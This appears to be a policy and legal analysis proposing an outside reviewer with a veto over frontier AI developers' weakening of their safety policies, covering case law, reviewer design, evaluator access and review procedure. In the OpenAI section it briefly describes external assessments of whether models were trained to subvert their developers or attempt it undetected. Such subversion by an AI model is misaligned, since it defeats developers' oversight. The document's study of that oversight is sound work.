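The November 2026 proposals by Anthropic's chief executive would give outsiders more power over models. Press accounts differ slightly on who could block a model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that state agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, describes government-approved testing and third-party audits "that could block unsafe AI systems", which might mean a private auditor could stop a release. Common Dreams reports that testing would be independent and the government could block models deemed unsafe.

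The state would most likely hold a statutory veto. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, called for independent evaluators with adequate funding and access, but said that the government should be able to "block or deter the deployment" of very dangerous models. The Decoder similarly reported that month that Amodei wanted qualified third parties to do the testing and an agency to block or withdraw models. He compared the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration. Regulators also seem to hold the discretion in his newer proposal for a waiting period, since Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that they could extend the 60 to 90 days.

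Dividing the work this way makes sense for models, because a private laboratory may have better testers and a public agency has more legitimacy when it stops a product. thezvi objects that neither testing nor auditing can enforce anything by itself, and asks Anthropic to explain how a law would provide enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a federal framework built around mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if the evaluation was late, so the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

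Amodei's fifth principle would also make permission to train or deploy more capable models depend on better safeguards. If Congress wrote those safety standards into law, a developer could no longer remove them by editing its policy, but it could still withdraw any promise that went beyond them. A veto over policy changes would therefore remain useful under his scheme, particularly in the first years, when the legal standards might be lower than the best companies' own.

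### The private nondelegation doctrine

Any American statute that gives a private reviewer binding power will face the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much governmental power a legislature may give to private bodies that no public agency supervises. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that would also bind other producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and objected especially that the rule-makers could have interests opposed to those of the businesses they regulated.

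Congress tried again, this time with a public commission in charge. The industry did much the same work as before, but boards of coal producers could now only propose minimum prices, which the commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the court upheld the new law because the boards worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices.

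An older case is closer to the veto considered here, because it concerned consent rather than rule-making. A Seattle ordinance allowed a charitable home for elderly poor people in a residential district only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property agreed in writing. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court held that the consent requirement violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process, because the neighbours had no official duty, could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons, and faced no review.

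*Roberge* rests on due process, which binds the states, so California could not avoid it by arguing that limits on Congress's power to delegate don't apply to a state legislature. But a professional reviewer would differ from the neighbours in Seattle if the statute gave it a precise test, excluded anyone with a stake in the outcome, required written reasons and allowed an appeal. A safety reviewer controlled by rival developers would be more vulnerable to challenge, since *Carter Coal* rested partly on that kind of conflict of interest.

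Two recent disputes show how much public supervision is enough. In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this unconstitutional because the FTC could not reject a rule merely for being unwise. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC add to, change or abolish the authority's rules. Three appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit, then accepted the rule-making arrangement.

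The appeals courts disagreed about enforcement. The authority could investigate racehorse owners and trainers, impose fines and go to court, and the FTC reviewed its penalties only afterwards. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought the FTC's general control over the authority was enough. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that it was not, because a private body could use enforcement powers without a public official's prior approval. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the rulings and told all three courts to reconsider them in light of a decision it had just made about telephone subsidies. A cautious drafter should allow for the Fifth Circuit's stricter view.

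That decision, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a private company that estimates how much telephone companies should pay into a subsidy fund. The challengers complained that the Federal Communications Commission simply accepted the company's figures. Relying on *Adkins*, the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the company's role was advisory and the commission made the final decision. An agency may therefore depend heavily on private experts if it keeps real authority over the result.

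The other dispute is about timing. FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington blocked any expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it, but allowed FINRA's own proceedings to continue. The court did not finally decide whether the scheme was constitutional, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The ruling suggests that government review must be available before a private decision does irreversible damage.

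Private approval is nevertheless common in American regulation. Listed companies must have their accounts audited by a private firm, and federal workplace rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised private laboratory. These arrangements have rarely caused concern, probably because the private experts apply known standards and a public agency decides whom to recognise and how to enforce the rules. They would do less to justify a safety reviewer's veto the more the reviewer was deciding how fast AI should advance rather than applying a test.

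The doctrine also would not apply to a veto in a developer's charter or in an ordinary contract, because the reviewer's power would come from the company. A legislature could therefore reward developers that adopted such a veto, for example with preference in government purchasing. If the reward were so valuable that no developer could do without it, a court might see adopting the veto as compulsory.

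### A private decision that an agency can overrule

These cases favour a statute in which the reviewer decides first and a public agency can replace its decision. A workable version might contain the following rules:

1. The statute defines a weakening and sets the test for approving one, so that the reviewer applies a legislative standard rather than its own preferences.
2. A developer must submit every proposed weakening to a reviewer that the agency has designated. By force of the statute, the policy in force continues to bind the developer while the proposal is under review.
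3. The reviewer approves or refuses all or part of the proposal and publishes its reasons, leaving out confidential details.
4. The developer may ask the agency to reconsider a refusal, and the agency may examine an approval on its own initiative. It looks at the whole question afresh and may approve, refuse or modify the change.
5. The agency can suspend a refusal temporarily if waiting for its decision would cause the developer irreparable harm.
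6. Only the agency or the attorney general can impose penalties or seek a court order. The reviewer can report a breach and supply evidence.

Rule 4 responds to the first horseracing decision, in which the FTC could check only whether a rule was consistent with the statute. Under rule 4, the agency would have to do more than confirm that the reviewer had followed its procedures. Rule 5 responds to *Alpine*, and rule 6 to the dispute over the horseracing authority's fines. Under rule 2, the legislature rather than the reviewer imposes the initial delay, which makes it harder to argue that a private body stopped the developer before any public authority had decided.

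Suppose a developer proposed to exclude more insiders from its security standard, as Anthropic did in version 2.2. The old footnote would remain in force. The reviewer might refuse the change because it found no new event and no compensating safeguard. The developer could then take its threat models to the agency, which might agree that the excluded insiders posed little danger and approve the change. If the developer had already stopped protecting against those insiders, the attorney general could sue it even if the agency later approved the new wording.

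In the illustrative model, a veto has a net value of 1.34 per proposal at the starting values. If an agency reviewed refusals and reversed half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones, the net value would rise to 2.52 − 0.48 − 0.5 = 1.54. If it reversed half of both, the net value would fall to 0.42. Leaving aside any extra delay, review raises the net value only if the agency is nearly three times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one.

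An agency with good staff might manage that, but one whose political leaders opposed restrictions on AI might reverse every refusal. The veto would then delay changes without preventing any, though the reviewer's published reasons would at least show what the agency had allowed. The statute could require the agency to answer those reasons in writing and let a court set aside an arbitrary decision by the agency. But if the statute made the agency's power a formality, the constitutional problem would return.

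A legislature should also avoid controlling what a developer may publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. A developer might argue that a veto over its safety policy similarly interferes with its speech. The statute would be safer from such a challenge if it let the developer publish any text it liked, including an attack on the reviewer, and controlled only which safety duties continued to apply.

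The EU would have more room to give a private body the final decision, as it already does with notified bodies. Under *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), however, EU institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not broad policy discretion, which also favours a precise test. The EU could require providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to submit framework changes under a version of Annex VII that adds the old framework as a baseline. The AI Office would supervise the reviewers.

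### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, so a veto enacted in California or New York might not last. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into President Trump's tax bill, and the House passed it. Amodei criticised the ban in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An executive order that December told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal those laws by order. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

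A state veto would normally remain valid under a federal statute that set only minimum duties, especially one that expressly allowed it, but not under one that reserved the whole subject of frontier AI safety to federal law. Even without such a reservation, federal law would override a state veto where the two conflicted, for example if a federal agency ordered a developer to replace a test that the state's reviewer insisted on keeping.

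If federal law overrode a state's statutory veto, a contractual veto might survive. In 1988 American Airlines changed its frequent-flyer rules, and members complained that it had devalued credits they had already earned. Federal law barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the federal law blocked the members' claims under Illinois's consumer fraud statute but allowed them to sue for breach of contract, because the airline had taken on those obligations itself. The outcome under a federal AI law would depend on its wording, but a developer or reviewer with a contractual veto would have good reason to keep it after a state enacted a statutory one.

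## Who the reviewer is, who pays it and what it may see

A charter, contract or statute can give the veto to almost anyone. Four kinds of body could plausibly use it: a non-profit evaluator such as METR, an audit or certification firm, a standing panel of experts, or an organisation set up jointly by several developers. Any of them would need access to the developer's confidential information, and someone would have to pay for the review.

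### Four kinds of reviewer

Non-profit evaluators know the most about how AI models behave, and METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and other flaws.

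Such groups are small, though. METR published that review on 8 May, almost ten weeks after the end of February, and Anthropic revised its safety policy twice in between. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, roughly what Anthropic took in every nine hours in the third quarter. METR has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models, so a company could withhold its next model after an unwelcome finding. Donors can also bring conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic.

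Large accounting firms have more staff, more insurance and long experience handling clients' secrets. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest one of the Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) for a basic check of whether a developer follows its policy. For a more thorough check, they would add an evaluation firm or specialists in the relevant risks. They also consider consultancies, law firms, and firms that audit AI systems or computer security.

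These firms may have other business with the developer. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to its roughly 470,000 staff, and a firm in that position might not want to offend its supplier. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the same client. A similar ban should apply to safety reviewers, and it should also cover favourable deals on the developer's products.

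A standing panel might include a retired judge, a security engineer, a biologist and someone who has run an AI evaluation team. This mix suits the work because deciding whether a developer's reasons justify a change is closer to judging than to testing. But part-time members depend heavily on their staff, who choose which documents the panel reads and which experts it hears from.

One model for a reviewer shared by several developers is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The companies fund the institute, its inspectors rate their plants, and the ratings affect what the companies pay for insurance. The companies had good reason to discipline one another, because a second accident might have closed all their plants. AI developers share some of that interest, but they compete for customers far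 more directly than regional electricity companies did. A shared reviewer could check one developer's claims about a rival against the rival's own documents, but it would also answer to several companies that might all want looser policies in the same year.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Exposure to lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator | Strong on models, weaker on law and procedure | Needs developers' permission for access; donors may have interests | Small | One large case could ruin it |
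| Audit or certification firm | Strong on records and controls, weaker on catastrophic risk | Weak if the developer hires it or buys its other services | Large | Insured, but an attractive target |
| Standing expert panel | Broad, if its staff are good | Strong if outsiders appoint and fund it | Moderate | Members may face personal claims |
| Body shared by developers | Strong, with knowledge of several companies | Weak when members want the same change | Moderate to large | Members can fund its defence, but antitrust claims are possible |

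A combination seems best. A small panel would hold the veto, hire an evaluator when a decision depended on a model's abilities, and use an audit firm to confirm that the developer's records were complete. The panel could replace either contractor without any gap in its veto power.

### What the reviewer must see

A reviewer can identify most weakenings by comparing the old and new policies, but it needs the developer's records to decide whether a weakening has a good reason. It should start with the papers that went to the board, including the alternatives the developer rejected. For example, a rejected draft that made a narrower change would count against the developer's claim that its proposal was suitably tailored under the *Rufo* test.

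Internal objections may be more useful still, because staff know which justifications their colleagues doubted. Under its policy, Anthropic already collects internal feedback on its Risk Reports and sends it to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It does not promise to do the same for revisions of the policy itself. A reviewer should receive staff comments on the draft revision, any written dissent from directors, and the trust's advice.

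The risk evidence must include more than tests of finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For instance, if a developer wants to drop a promise about monitoring, the reviewer needs to know how many of the developer's internal systems the monitors cover and how staff respond to alarms.

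Release plans show when a commitment would start to apply. Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. A reviewer with the release calendar could have asked whether the approaching launch explained the change.

Homewood and colleagues sort a compliance reviewer's sources into four groups:

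- structural information about how a company means to govern itself, such as organisation charts
- procedural information about how it carries out its policies, such as internal reports
- operational information about what happens in practice, including interviews with staff
- technical information about models and infrastructure

Change reviewers would mostly need the middle two. They would need technical information mainly for the equivalence test.

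The paper also suggests translating a safety policy into a list of controls and checking whether each exists. A change reviewer could reuse that list to see which controls a revision would remove. Under the paper's options, a company that fails a compliance review might carry on as before, or delay certain actions until it complies either in key areas or everywhere. Reviews might take place on request, at fixed intervals, or after a particular event, and a proposed revision would count as one.

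The developer should have to prove the case for the change, so that missing evidence counts against it. This gives a change reviewer an advantage over an evaluator, who may have nothing to publish if a company withholds the data. But a developer could still submit only the evidence that favours the change. One of its senior officers should therefore sign a statement that the evidence is complete, and the reviewer should be free to ask staff whether that is true.

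The reviewer will not see some material, such as legal advice, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep it from opponents in court. The reviewer can instead ask for the underlying facts and a list of the withheld documents with their dates and authors, like the one parties to American lawsuits commonly must provide. Without such a list, managers could hide an engineer's objection by sending it through the legal department.

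A listed company's release plans could move its share price, so the reviewer's staff could not trade on them. US rules also restrict a company from giving such information selectively to shareholders who might trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. A reviewer that holds a special share should therefore sign a confidentiality agreement before receiving anything.

### Security and published reasons

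An outside reviewer who holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) escalates security alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours and has its security tested or audited at least once a year. In August it disclosed that attackers had nevertheless stolen a key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

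The reviewer could avoid holding copies by reading documents in a secure room at the developer's office, with a log of every file it opens. The log protects the developer, but the developer can also infer from it what the reviewer suspects. Only the security team should see it, not the executives who proposed the revision.

Confidentiality also limits what the reviewer can publish. The reviewer could write full reasons for the board and for any appeal, and a shorter public version. If it refused the edit on insiders, the public version could state which clause it refused, which test the clause failed, and that the developer had shown no event that justified the change. It would leave out which systems hold the model's weights and how many people can access them. The reviewer should also explain how much the omitted material affected its decision.

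A developer can avoid awkward redactions by leaving evidence out of a document. In its updated review of the February report, METR noted that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. A change reviewer should be able to require publication of any fact it relied on, unless the fact is in a short list of protected categories, such as customer data or details useful to an attacker.

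### Anthropic's terms

Developers gave outsiders more freedom as 2026 went on. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic had recently become more open.

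Anthropic's policy already had fairly generous terms for external review of Risk Reports. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic may redact their copy only where it needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also comment on whether the public redactions strike a reasonable balance and whether the redacted material matters to their disagreements.

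Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. The rule covers the people doing the review and everyone above them in their organisation. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with it and similar companies. Because of the word "entirely", a group could earn nine-tenths of its income from AI developers and still qualify.

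On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an embedded team of six from METR. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The evaluators cannot see customer data or legally privileged material. Anthropic also withholds model architecture because they may also work for other companies, though it tries to share this information when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

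According to CNA, METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and is developing three tiers of it. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

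METR's team could presumably call a revision of the safety policy unwise, since the policy shapes the practices the team studies, but it could not stop the revision. The team's broad access is still a useful precedent because it covers much of what someone reviewing policy changes would need.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on their task, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

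Apollo will place six researchers inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would reveal intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

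METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, as thezvi notes. The two also intend a follow-on study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model, information that a reviewer of safety policy changes would also want.

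Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. A reviewer with a veto should not be discussing a sale to the company it reviews, even if it would probably refuse.

| | Anthropic: external review of Risk Reports | Anthropic: METR's embedded team | OpenAI: the four assessors |
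|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The report, with only the redactions the law or legal rights require | Roughly what internal risk teams have, with a few categories excluded | An agreed scope for each assessor, limited for Apollo to particular claims, models and periods |
| Redaction | Reviewers protect confidential facts but are otherwise free to publish | Anthropic may cut material in narrow categories | OpenAI may cut confidential material; for Apollo this includes evidence behind a conclusion |
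| Contact with staff | Anthropic expects to answer follow-up questions | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Mostly people OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Conflict rules | No financial interest or close personal ties, including among superiors | No equity and no financial or operational dependence; separation from METR's other projects | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
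| Disputes | Reviewers can publish their objections | METR can question redactions in public | A protocol for resolving disputes; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Being able to complain in public is a reasonable remedy for an evaluator, whose main product is a published report, but it would be a poor one for a reviewer who needs a particular document to make a decision by a deadline.

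Critics compared OpenAI's terms with a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The article also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the companies'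 announcements.

Three safety researchers also called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired them, reportedly over how they had shared information during an outside safety collaboration. They may have a grudge, but they know the process well. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, current staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

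OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Standards are indeed lacking, but Anthropic had announced much broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI could not have thought such access impossible.

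The rule on informal statements would be particularly awkward for a change reviewer. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Under a similar rule, if an engineer told the reviewer that her team had objected to a revision, the reviewer could mention the objection only if the company admitted it or a document proved it. The reviewer should be able to rely on such testimony without naming the employee, after giving the company a chance to reply.

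Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes little sense for a reviewer's refusal to approve a policy change, which usually reveals only that the developer asked for a weaker rule and did not get it.

### Who chooses and pays: the Gujarat experiment

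In all these arrangements, the developer chooses its own reviewer. The best evidence on how this affects reviewers' honesty comes from a study of factories in India, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

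The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed about half in a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers also remeasured the same chimneys at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

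Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of readings for particulate pollution were above the legal limit. The engineers' measurements suggested that the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Owners apparently made these cuts because they expected honest reports to lead to trouble with the regulator.

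The economists changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or checking. This matters for safety policies because random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy, but checking would not. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but repeating a judgement about whether a developer's reasons were good enough doesn't produce a true value to compare the first judgement with.

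Parts of the reviewer's work can still be checked. Someone could give the reviewer a mock revision with a weakening hidden in a definition and see whether it notices. Two groups could decide the same cases without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, at least one is unreliable, though agreement proves less, because both might share a bias towards the developer. Some predictions can also be checked later. If the reviewer accepts that a safeguard will take 18 months to build, someone can look again after 18 months.

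A reviewer will make too few decisions for anyone to measure its accuracy well. If a later panel of experts thought that two of its ten decisions were wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying error rate would run from about 3 to 56 per cent, a range that could fit an excellent reviewer or a useless one. Paying reviewers for accuracy is therefore a bad idea here, and paying them by the number of approvals or refusals would be worse.

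Random assignment also needs a pool of competent reviewers, and frontier AI may have only a handful, though California's new register of auditors may eventually add more. With a single standing panel, the closest equivalent is to choose its members partly at random. Central payment transfers best to frontier AI, because it removes the reviewer's fear of losing the client without requiring anyone to measure the quality of the reviewer's decisions.

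### The Meta Oversight Board

Meta already funds a body that can overrule it, the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts the company has removed or left up. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the board's members and staff, and Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. However, Meta can decline to add more when the money runs low, which gives it some influence in the long run.

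The company chose the first four co-chairs, then selected the other original members jointly with them. Trustees formally appoint members for three-year terms and can renew those terms twice. They may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the member's decisions. A new reviewer could copy this removal rule, but its founding members would look more independent if someone other than the developer chose the people who selected them.

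Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and it appears to have done so consistently. The board's policy recommendations are only advisory, though Meta must respond to them publicly. By the board's own count, Meta has implemented or made progress on roughly three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. Meta may be more willing to accept the least burdensome ones.

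In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined.

In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct without first asking its Oversight Board for an opinion. In April the board criticised the company for acting hastily, but it could only recommend that Meta assess the effects. AI developers' safety policies need the opposite arrangement. The outside body's decisions should bind the company on changes to the rules, and the company should handle most individual cases itself.

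In 2021 the board said that Facebook, now Meta, had not been fully forthcoming with it about a programme that gave prominent users' posts an extra layer of review. A generous endowment does not give a reviewer the right to see documents, so the contract or charter must grant that right separately.

### Lawsuits against the reviewer

Three groups might sue a reviewer. The developer could claim that the reviewer leaked secrets, defamed the company or breached its contract by refusing a change. Investors could claim that a careless refusal cost them money. People injured by a model could claim that the reviewer carelessly approved the removal of a safeguard that would have protected them.

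People harmed after a careless review may be able to sue the reviewer. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who agrees to provide a service that protects third parties can be liable for physical harm if they provide it carelessly and a further condition is met, such as the victim having relied on the service. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a worker pursue such a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved an extinguisher that exploded. In 2021, a French appeals court ruled that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent over breast implants made by a company it had certified.

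If sued, a safety reviewer could argue that it had only allowed a company to change a document, and that the company decided what to do afterwards. That defence might well succeed, but it could take years and cost millions of dollars. People suing the developer would also subpoena the reviewer's files.

Liability could bias the reviewer if only one side could sue. The reviewer would have a reason to refuse every change, including good ones, if only victims could sue, and to approve every change if only the developer could. Complete immunity would remove this bias, but it would also protect a reviewer that did no real work. A sensible compromise is to protect the reviewer from liability for honest mistakes but not for fraud, deliberate leaks or failing to conduct any real review.

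A developer can waive its own claims against the reviewer by contract and promise to pay for the reviewer's defence if others sue. Because it cannot waive other people's claims, only a legislature could fully protect the reviewer from them, perhaps in the same statute that created the veto.

### A specification for the reviewer

The reviewer should be a panel of five with a permanent staff. A nominating committee with no members from frontier developers would publish a list of ten qualified candidates. The developer could reject two without giving reasons, and the committee would draw the five members by lot from the rest. This would let the developer exclude someone it found intolerable without letting it choose its own reviewers. At Anthropic, the trust might appoint part of the committee, since it already approves outside reviewers.

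Members would serve a single, non-renewable term, so that none would need anyone's favour to keep the job. A three-year term would suit a three-year veto. If the veto were permanent, staggered six-year terms would ensure that some experienced members remained. Members could not work for a frontier developer or accept money from one in the two years before or after serving. During their term, they and their households could not own shares in one except through broad investment funds. The same rules should cover senior staff, and contractors should disclose their clients and major donors.

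The developer would pay for the whole term in advance, into a trust it could not control. A rough budget might be $15 million a year: $1.5 million for the members, $7.5 million for 15 staff, and $6 million for outside specialists, offices and security. Three years would cost $45 million, or $60 million with a $15 million reserve for lawsuits. That total is less than eight hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If several developers used the panel, each could pay in proportion to its revenue, and none could reduce its share during the term.

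Only an independent arbitrator could remove a member, and only for incapacity, a serious undisclosed conflict, a deliberate leak or persistent neglect of the work. The developer could bring a complaint but could not suspend the member while the arbitrator considered it. New eligibility rules, such as age or term limits, would not apply to members already serving, a protection that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lacked in practice. If a member left early, the committee would draw a replacement from the remaining candidates within 30 days.

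The developer would give up all claims against the panel, its members and its staff for decisions they made in good faith, and would have to use the appeal procedure instead. The trust would pay defence costs as they arose, because a member who had to wait for repayment might settle or resign first. The trust would buy insurance against claims by outsiders. Members would remain liable for fraud and for deliberately disclosing secrets, unless they did so to report a suspected crime to the authorities.

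## Procedure, limits and appeal

A developer subject to a veto needs to know how long a decision will take, which policy it must follow in the meantime and where it can appeal. Since 1975, American stock exchanges have worked under a procedure that covers these points. They write their own rules but need the SEC's permission to change most of them. The SEC is a public agency, so this is a precedent for the procedure but not for giving a private reviewer a veto.

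### How the SEC reviews exchange rules

Under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* in the U.S. Code), an exchange files the text of a proposed rule change with the SEC, along with a short statement of the basis and purpose. It must also post the proposal on its website within two business days, according to an SEC release in the Federal Register. The SEC then publishes a notice and invites comments.

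The SEC then has 45 days from publication to approve the change, refuse it or open formal proceedings. It can take up to 45 days more if it publishes its reasons or the exchange agrees. If it opens proceedings, it must offer the exchange a hearing and explain why it might refuse the change. It must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension.

The SEC must approve a change that it finds consistent with the securities laws and refuse one if it cannot make that finding, so missing evidence counts against the exchange. If the SEC does not decide by the deadline, the law treats the change as approved.

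Some changes take effect as soon as the exchange files them, including fee changes, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative changes. The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days, and if it does, it must open proceedings on the change. It suspended changes to the fees for a data product called cToM, according to a Federal Register notice (2021). A suspension does not invalidate the rule for the time it was in force.

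A safety reviewer could copy this sequence, but not the list of changes that take effect at once, because an interpretation that gives the public less protection should wait for approval. The SEC's treatment of past actions would also fit badly. Traders who relied on a rule need to know that their trades stand, but a developer that mislabelled a change that weakened its policy has no similar claim to protection. An honest mistake need not lead to a payment, however.

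### From filing to decision

For a weakening, a workable timetable might run as follows, counting from publication:

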